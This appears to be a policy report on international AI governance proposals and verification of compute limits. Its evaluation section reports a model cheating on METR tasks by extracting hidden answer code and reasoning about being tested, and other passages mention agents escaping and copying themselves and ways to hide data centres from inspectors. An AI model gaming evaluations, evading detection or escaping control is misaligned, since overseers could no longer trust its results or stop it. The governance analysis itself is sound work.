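Suppose a developer takes six months to train each new model and four weeks to test it. A floor that requires the tests delays each release by four weeks. If the developer hires more testers and finishes in one week, it can release the model three weeks sooner. If a limit on pace allowed only one new frontier model a year, faster testing would not bring the next release forward, so the developer would have less reason to rush the tests. The wait that Amodei recommends before a new model helps to build the next one would also limit pace.

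The distinction between a safety standard and a halt blurs when nobody knows how to meet the standard. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, calls for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. This is a safety requirement, but it would halt development of superintelligence for as long as scientists disagreed.

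### Plans for a UN institution

Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. The leaders who signed it asked companies for tests and independent evaluation, and asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Their most ambitious request was for UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and enable verification.

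The leaders therefore promised only to discuss such an institution. Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) describes the call as one for binding oversight, but the text that the President of the Republic of Finland published would not bind any state. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text sets no technical thresholds and creates neither an agency nor a global testing regime. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch.

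Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. In 1985, for example, states agreed on a framework convention on the ozone layer when they could not yet agree to cut ozone-depleting chemicals, and they later added those cuts through the Montreal Protocol.

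Balakrishnan wanted testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave, but he did not present a draft. He also suggested that an institution might take on some functions of the ITU, which sets technical standards for telecommunications, and the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. An AI version of the ITU could help laboratories standardize how they test models, but only something like the IAEA would check whether a state had hidden a training run.

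On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres then urged UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He leaves office at the end of December, so most of this work will fall to his successor.

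Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* explains that the summit aimed to find common principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems. The summit was not meant to produce a treaty or binding rules. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres warned against a race to the bottom on safety standards and against assuming that one model fits every country. These two aims can conflict, because if each state adapts the standards as it likes, a developer can move to the state that has weakened them most.

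The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of computing chips that these countries could share. A UN official said rich countries have about 500 teams to respond to AI incidents, compared with six in low-income countries. But more capacity in Barbados or Kenya would not slow a developer in California unless those countries used it to test models and rejected the ones that failed.

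### What could the institution do?

An AGI panel convened by former presidents of the UN General Assembly made some non-binding recommendations in 2025. According to The Millennium Project, the panel included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue.

The panel's chair, Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, summarises its four main proposals:

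- An observatory would track research relevant to AGI and warn governments early about security problems.
- A certification system would check that an AGI is secure, under control, not deceptive, and aligned with human values.
- A framework convention would set shared objectives, with flexible protocols for managing risks and sharing benefits.
- A feasibility study would examine whether the UN needs an AGI agency.

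The observatory would be the easiest to set up, because the UN's Scientific Panel already does part of its work. The certification system would restrain developers more, but it depends on tests that don't exist yet. Evaluators can show that a model deceived them in a particular test, but not that it will never deceive anyone, particularly if it can recognise when they are testing it.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies, each with a different function. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus about risks and opportunities. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help states apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give countries without their own developers access to advanced AI. An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers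 together and give them computing power and access to models.

Only the Governance Organisation would directly limit what developers do, though the others could make its rules easier to accept. The Collaborative could offer countries access to AI in return for meeting the standards, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons. But wider access could spread dangerous capabilities, and the Safety Project might draw researchers away from the companies whose models most need safety work.

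### What companies promised in Paris

The government initiatives had so far asked things of companies without getting their signatures. On 9 November, President Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, and some of the companies signed his Paris Call for AI safety and security. The full text, which appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains promises of very different strength:

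- Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- Developers will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
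- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and they recognise the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
- Everyone will share information about serious incidents and explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

The shutdown promise is the most useful, because it covers the stages at which agents escaped in 2026, but a developer can't switch off an agent that has copied itself to someone else's computers. The evaluation promise is weaker. Developers will support evaluation in a way "consistent with existing practices", so a company that already gives outside testers a few days with a model may not have to change anything. The signatories also promise strict compliance with the safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which adds no obligation in countries without such standards.

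Clearer liability could matter more than any of these promises, because a developer that had to pay for its victims' losses would have a stronger reason to be careful. But the governments promised only to recognise the problem, not to pass a law.

The list of signatories changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Dutch version, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. The text changed too. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the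 areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version doesn't.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call. The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) complained that the call "lacks teeth". The complaint is fair, because the signatories set no shared limit on the risk a model may pose, and the call has no penalties. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also finds it unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

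The Paris Call gives the OECD no formal role, although ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that OECD and UN representatives attended the meeting. The Call mentions the Hiroshima process only as earlier groundwork and relies on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science for evaluation methods. The OECD could still be useful, since it already publishes companies' answers in a common format and could do the same with test results.

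In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before entering a market, a condition the call itself does not contain. If enough countries adopted this condition, a company that refused to sign would lose customers, but one that signed and then broke its promises would lose them only if someone checked whether it had kept its promises.

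### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, had already worked out a way to combine market access with checks. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or models. It would work as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for supervising civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into national law, and its own regulator applies them to developers.
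3. The organisation examines the state's laws and how well the regulator enforces them. If they are good enough, it certifies the state.
4. Certified states ban imports of products from uncertified states if AI contributed to them.
5. They also stop exporting specialised chips and other important inputs to uncertified states.
6. A state can be required to apply both bans in order to keep its own certificate, so it can't profit by trading with the states that the others exclude.

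ICAO's audits and the FAA's ratings already work partly this way. Another model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and has its secretariat at the OECD in Paris. Its members review one another, and it publicly lists countries with serious failings, whose banks then often face extra checks abroad. The United States and China are both members, which shows that a body closely connected with the OECD can include China.

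Certifying states means that foreign inspectors don't need to enter a laboratory. A national regulator examines the developer's code and test results, and the organisation examines the regulator. This eases the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control. It also leaves detailed supervision to authorities that can fine companies and close data centres.

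The import ban would be hard to apply. If a carmaker used an AI model from an uncertified country to design its brakes, customs officers couldn't tell by looking at the car and would have to rely on the carmaker's records. The chip ban looks stronger because so few companies make advanced chips.

A certificate would also be only as reliable as the audit behind it. An AI regulator might trust a national champion too much, as the FAA did with Boeing on the 737 MAX. Auditors would find it politically hard to fail a state as powerful as the United States. The plan also leaves out military AI, so a government could continue dangerous work in a defence project without breaking the standards.

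### Red lines and a halt

CeSIA's criticism of the Paris Call fits its earlier work helping to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN on 22 September 2025. ABC Color's *Premios Nobel y científicos piden una institución internacional para poner límites* (2025) reports that more than 200 people and 70 organisations signed this call for a binding agreement on things AI must never do. The signatories wanted governments to reach it by the end of 2026. A month before that deadline, Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussing a framework.

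The campaign suggested possible red lines, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission, but did not settle on a final list. Developers would have to prove their systems were safe before selling them, as drug makers do. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, one of the organisations behind the call, thought a new institution would probably have to define the limits, supervise compliance and intervene when someone crossed a line.

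Most of these red lines would form a floor, because a developer could keep improving its models as fast as it liked while avoiding the forbidden behaviour. A ban on AI that improves itself would also limit pace, but its effect would depend heavily on its wording. Glenn's slides include a rule from the head of Microsoft AI that people should shut down a system if it can improve itself, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. Under this rule, a system that did only three of these things could continue, even if it was already very dangerous.

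The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wants to stop much earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and supervise runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models.

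Running at 10^15 operations a second each, 30,000 chips would reach the upper limit of 10^24 operations in just over nine hours. Inspectors would therefore have to watch large data centres continuously, and the draft requires owners to have any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips monitored. Sixteen chips at the same speed would need about two years to reach the limit, so someone with a small unmonitored cluster could not quickly train a forbidden model.

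A limit on computation becomes weaker as developers find more efficient training methods. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, a training run of 10^24 operations three years from now would achieve as much as one of 8 × 10^24 today. MIRI's draft would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would be much harder to enforce than the limit on training, because a researcher can work out a better method on a laptop. States that broke the agreement could face sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

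### The proposals and the five tests

| Proposal | Kind | Covers the racers | Limits something measurable | Makes breaches detectable | Makes breaches costly | Can be revised in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Floor | Not the US or China at launch | Capability thresholds, not yet chosen | An institution might enable it | No penalty | Not settled |
| Singapore's convention | Floor | Open to all states | Left to negotiators | Left to negotiators | Left to negotiators | Yes, if states agree on new protocols |
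| Paris Call | Floor | OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google or Meta | No | Partly, through evaluators and whistleblowers | Only if liability laws follow | Methods should keep up with models |
| Guterres's framework | Floor | Addressed to all UN members | Not yet | Independent oversight, without details | No penalty | Not settled |
| AGI panel's plan | Floor | Open to all states | Certification, without agreed tests | An observatory and certifiers | Loss of a certificate | Flexible protocols |
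| Ho and colleagues' Governance Organisation | Floor | States that join | Standards still to be written | Possible monitoring | Depends on its members | Depends on how fast it sets standards |
| Trager and colleagues' certification | Floor | States that need members' chips or markets, civilian AI only | Partly, through audits of laws and regulators | Audits of states | Loss of trade and chips | Yes, if members update the standards |
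| AI Red Lines | Mostly a floor | All states, if they agree | Depends on each line | A new institution | Loss of market access | Not settled |
| MIRI's draft | Limit on pace | US and China as leaders | Yes, training computation | Chip tracking and inspections | Sanctions or force | A technical body could change the thresholds |

Trager and colleagues' plan and MIRI's draft cover penalties most fully, but both are scholars' proposals that no government has signed. The texts that governments have signed are vaguer. Singapore's idea could in principle combine the two approaches if states put a certification scheme into one of the convention's protocols.

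### Is a safety floor enough?

Supporters of a safety floor can argue that companies are able to meet it. Companies already run safety tests, and they can still sell the products that pass. Balakrishnan told the Assembly that superpower rivalry and the money at stake had made it too late for a halt. He compared safeguards to a car's brakes, which let the driver go fast without crashing.

Developers can meet minimum safety standards and still race. A standard can require brakes because engineers know how to make them, but nobody knows how to reliably control an AI that is much more capable than its makers. If solving that problem takes ten years and building such an AI takes three, tests can't close the seven-year gap. Tests could stop a release if they detected the danger, but a standard that blocked every release for seven years would be a limit on the pace of development.

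Negotiators may also set the minimum standard too low. They can most easily agree on what every company already does, as the Paris wording on existing practices suggests. Companies could then truthfully say they met an international standard that had not made any of them more careful.

### Could a limit on pace hold?

The main argument for a limit is that it gives researchers time, and governments time to build the institutions they are only now discussing. A limit may also be easier to define than safety. People can disagree for months about whether a model is safe, but inspectors can calculate the most computation a training run could have used from the number of chips in a data centre and how long they ran.

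The greatest difficulty with a halt is that it makes cheating more profitable. Suppose developers A and B share the market equally under a halt, and A could take all 100 units by secretly carrying on, instead of the 80 in the original example. At a 10% danger, A's expected profit would be 90 units from cheating and 50 from complying. With a penalty of 60 units, the chance of detection would have to be at least 67% to deter A, compared with 37% before. A halt therefore needs much better inspectors than a floor does. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

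A halt would also delay medical and other benefits, and countries that are behind might see it as a way to keep them behind. Critics also worry that if companies go on collecting chips and ideas during the halt, they could make a sudden jump in capability once governments lift it. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would control chips and research as well as training, but each additional control gives governments more power over ordinary scientists and companies.

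A narrower limit would avoid some of these costs. Governments could restrict only the use of AI to carry out AI research without human direction, and let companies keep selling their models and improving them in other ways. The agreed penalties could then continue to outweigh the gain from cheating. But inspectors would have to find out whether people or AI systems were doing a company's research, which is harder than counting its chips.

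## Can a safety limit be defined and checked?

Inspectors can count chips, but the count is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Tests of dangerous capabilities can give very different results depending on the method. By the end of 2026, governments could learn a good deal about large, declared data centres but had no reliable way to find small, hidden ones.

### How a compute threshold works

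A compute threshold counts the floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, each of which is a single sum or multiplication. The basic calculation is:

operations = chips × useful operations per second × seconds

The earlier examples assume a chip speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly what an Nvidia H100 can do in theory. In practice the chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so a realistic figure is 4 × 10^14. At that speed, one chip would take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer who wants to finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) needs about 29,000 chips.

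If a better method then gives the same result with a third of the computation, the developer needs only 9,600 chips for 100 days. That is 3.3 × 10^25 operations, so an equally capable model falls below the threshold. To keep covering such models, legislators have to cut the threshold to a third of its original level, and to a ninth after another threefold gain in efficiency. Each cut also brings more developers under the rule.

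There is little agreement on the right figure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a figure. Two would forbid training above 10^27 operations, one would forbid it above 10^25, and MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at 10^24.

A threshold also has to cover later training, because developers usually train a model further after the main run, for example by rewarding it for solving hard problems. Another company could take a finished open-weight model and make it much better at hacking with a small fraction of the original computation. If the law counted only the new computation, that company would stay far below the threshold. MIRI's draft therefore has a separate limit of 10^23 operations for this later training.

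Heavy use of a finished model is harder to cover. The same 29,000 chips could run the model for the next 100 days and do another 10^26 operations, none of which count as training. The developer could have the model reason longer about each problem, or run thousands of copies that work together. Two of the proposals also limit processing speed, to 10^19 or 10^20 operations a second. The lower figure is the theoretical speed of about 10,000 H100s. This kind of limit can apply to running a model as well as training it.

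These weaknesses make a compute threshold a poor definition of danger, but it is still a useful way for a regulator to identify which developers to examine more closely.

### What does a capability threshold measure?

A capability threshold could use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it.

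In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The test result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
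| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given, beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a treaty required a licence for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would not need one under METR's standard method but would under the other two. METR believes that the wording of a task also affects how often a model cheats, so even if negotiators agreed on one method in advance, testers could get a different result by rephrasing the instructions.

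METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded from other OpenAI test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but a company could easily challenge a regulator who blocked a release on such grounds.

METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation, which makes any good behaviour hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Testers can't find out whether it had by questioning the finished model, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

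The evaluation wasn't fully independent either. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What the government institutes found

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI, and these institutes are trying to make their methods comparable. Their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada,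 the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network's third joint exercise tested AI agents. *International joint testing exercise*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists nine participants, not including the United States. In the part that Singapore led, testers used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. In their best languages, the two models behaved safely in about 57% and 35% of cases. Pass rates had reached about 99% in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, although the models and topics were different.

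The testers in this exercise used other AI models as judges, and these disagreed with human judges in about 23% or 28% of cases, depending on the model. The AI judges were too lenient in most languages. If a safety standard required agents to pass 95% of such tests, errors this large could easily decide whether an agent passed.

The British institute led a second part, which tested the models' hacking skills on two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. In 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, the models had run into faults in the test software. They could still have solved these tasks another way, and more capable models probably would have. But such faults can make a model look less dangerous than it is, which is a worse error for a safety limit than making it look more dangerous.

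In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, bring out a model's full abilities and keep logs. The guidance could become the equivalent of the OECD's test guidelines for chemicals, but it doesn't oblige any government to accept another's results. It also doesn't set a level at which a model is too dangerous to release. The French institute separately recommends that evaluators with limited resources begin by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Governments that want a capability threshold would have to answer the same questions.

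### Seven ways to check

Once states have agreed on a limit, they have to check that declared data centres keep to it and that nobody is running undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends several largely independent layers of checks, so that one can catch what another misses. The table compares seven such layers.

| Layer | What it can reveal | What it misses | Does it exist in 2026? | Secrets at risk |
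|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Small or well-hidden sites, and what the chips compute | Yes | Few |
| Chip registry | Who has each new chip, and where | Older or smuggled chips, and what the chips compute | Only partial records | Locations of sensitive sites |
| Features built into chips | Which programs and models a chip ran | Chips without the features | Some, but not proven against a major power | Models and data, if the protection fails |
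| Separate monitoring devices | Whether activity matches the declaration | Sites without the devices | Small pilots | Models and data, if the devices leak |
| Visiting inspectors | Equipment, records and staff accounts | Changes between visits | The methods exist, but no international AI inspectorate | Whatever the inspectors see |
| Evaluators inside companies | Training, incidents and internal use | Companies that don't admit them | Yes, at a few companies | Research methods and plans |
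| Whistleblowers | Deliberate deception | Small, loyal teams | National schemes only | Whatever the informant knows |

### Finding the data centres and the chips

Governments can look for data centres without the owner's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explains that satellites can photograph cooling equipment and detect heat, while customs and bank records may show who is buying chips. An owner could hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping the heat into a lake or putting the chips inside a power station.

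Large data centres are much easier to detect than small ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks much like a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. They cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

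The training run with 29,000 chips would therefore be fairly easy to find. But if efficiency tripled, the developer could use 9,600 chips, just below the size that satellites reliably detect. The developer could also do this without any gain in efficiency, by training for 300 days instead of 100.

A chip registry would begin at the factory. This is feasible because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the special memory they need. Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect further work could trace many of the others but would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If these were as fast as H100s, they would be enough for more than thirty of the 29,000-chip training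 runs at once.

The owner of a registered chip could still move it secretly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking a chip's location by timing how long it takes to reply to a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond and has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can't be more than 400 kilometres away. The owner can't make the chip seem closer than it is, because they can delay the reply but can't speed it up. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill that would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check. A full registry would be more sensitive, because an enemy could use it to find which buildings to bomb or break into.

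### Checking what the chips do

A registry can't show whether chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose to check this with cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short code that a computer calculates from a set of data. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but anyone who later receives the data can confirm that it hasn't changed. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

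1. While the chips run, the data centre produces commitments for the programs, data and models they use.
2. The developer gives the commitments to the other side and keeps everything else secret.
3. Later, the developer sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both sides have inspected and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitments and check it against the agreed rules. The tests can also remain secret, so that developers can't prepare for them.
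5. Only the results leave the neutral data centre.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating a random sample of its steps. If 5% of the steps in the developer's record are false, repeating 60 gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one false step. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. Sampling exposes only lies about declared chips, because a secret run elsewhere would not be in the record.

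Commitments could come from the chips themselves. Some recent Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, which lets people run a program on private data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues think adding new features would take several years, and a rival could never fully inspect a finished chip without destroying it. Separate devices on the network cables might take only several months of focused work to develop. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so inspectors wouldn't have to trust either side's processors. Baker and colleagues also suggest power meters, which could show whether the declared work accounts for all of a site's computation.

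Early trials are under way. Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the British institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected one another's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. Harack considers this method good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to keep state secrets from the United States or China. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the firm is testing network devices on one rack of Nvidia chips. One rack holds far fewer than 29,000 chips, and Amodo has a reason to be optimistic because it builds these tools. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes the failures.

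### Inspectors and resident evaluators

Inspectors can begin sooner because they mostly use familiar methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable now, but notes that they need a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors with enough access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, goes further and would require owners to switch off chips if inspectors can't establish what they are doing. This would make cheating difficult, but governments would have the same worries about exposure that have prevented arms control agreements.

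Visiting inspectors may also arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who work inside a company can follow a model through training and see how the company handles warnings.

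Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators can publish their findings without the company's approval. Anthropic can black out only the kinds of information agreed in advance, and METR can complain publicly if Anthropic blacks out too much. METR has more freedom under this arrangement than when it tested OpenAI's model in June. But Anthropic doesn't show the team customer data or legal correspondence, and normally withholds the design of its models because METR may also work for its competitors.

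OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

Financial ties can compromise evaluators too. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it while the two run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it.

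The American nuclear industry is an example of a stricter arrangement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A plant can't send these inspectors away, whereas an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily could stop doing so.

### Whistleblowers and secret research

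An employee can reveal what no camera or power meter would show, such as an order to hide a test result. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which Merrill Lynch paid $415 million and three informants received $83 million of it. An AI scheme could offer similar rewards. In a secret state project, however, the staff might be few and loyal, or afraid for their families. Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their relatives.

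Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators whom their company has invited. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. A safety standard would have to specify what employees may tell evaluators, so that they don't have to guess what could get them dismissed.

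Informants matter most for a ban on research, because researchers may need very little equipment. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so at some point researchers need more chips and become easier to detect. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to monitor. But if AI systems take over the research, a government would have to look for copies of software instead of people.

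### How much do several layers add?

If three independent layers each have a 30% chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 66%. In the earlier example, that would be enough to make developer A keep the testing rule, which required 37%, but just short of enough to enforce a halt, which required 67%. A fourth such layer would raise the chance to 76%.

The layers are not completely independent, however. A state that put smuggled chips in an underground site and chose the staff for their loyalty would weaken the registry, the satellites and the whistleblower scheme at once. Commercial developers would find this much harder because they need customers, investors and thousands of employees. The layers could therefore be adequate for supervising companies but fail to reassure two rival governments.

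### Could verification be ready in time?

In one of the more optimistic estimates, Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. The estimate allowed for rapid gains in efficiency and for training spread over many small data centres. Writing alone in April 2026, Harack still expected a fuller system to take "a few years" of research, engineering and policymaking. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but warned that many of the tools had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

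Koopmanschap and Barten are more sceptical that hidden sites can be found. They think governments could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody were hiding them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. If a state tries to conceal its chips, others can't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

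Gains in efficiency could strengthen the sceptics' case during the five years that the optimists want. If efficiency tripled every year, training the model that took 29,000 chips for 100 days would take about 1,100 chips for the same time after three years, and about 120 after five, which would almost fit in a single shipping container. The most advanced models would probably need far more computation by then than today's do, so governments could still supervise the leading developers, but they would struggle to stop others from building a model as capable as today's best.

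These estimates are compatible, because Harack and colleagues mainly consider declared data centres, while Koopmanschap and Barten identify hidden ones as the weakest point. A registry could narrow the gap by recording every new chip from the day an agreement began, so that governments would only have to search for chips sold earlier. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends starting international tracking soon because delay makes it harder. Governments could begin the registry before agreeing on a limit, since they would need it to enforce almost any limit.

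## Can it work without the United States or China?

Inspectors can check a data centre only if its host country lets them in, and most of the world's largest data centres are in the United States and China. Neither government has accepted an international limit on its developers. The table shows how much of the industry a standard would still cover if one or both stayed out, based on the UN panel's figures for 2025.

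| Who stays out | Notable AI models made inside | Share of computing power inside (500 largest known clusters) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 107 | 100% |
| China | 72 | 85% |
| The United States | 48 | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 10% |

These figures count developers by where they are based. An American company that sells in Europe has to follow European law there, so a standard can apply to some developers based outside the countries that adopt it. But probably few of the 13 models from the rest of the world were close to the frontier.

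### The American position

The American government objects more to international control of AI than to safety testing. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan says that the UN, the OECD and other bodies have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape some of their standards. But it also tells the government's own testers to evaluate frontier models for national security threats.

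In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. That week President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had inspectors. In 2026 the United States voted against appointing the UN's Scientific Panel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

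The administration's main objection is that rules could slow American companies while less scrupulous rivals caught up. The history of biological weapons supports this worry, since the Soviet Union joined a ban on them and then broke it. American officials could also object that states without frontier developers hold a majority at the UN and might use a safety treaty to demand technology or money. These are good reasons to refuse a treaty without verification, but verification would make them much weaker.

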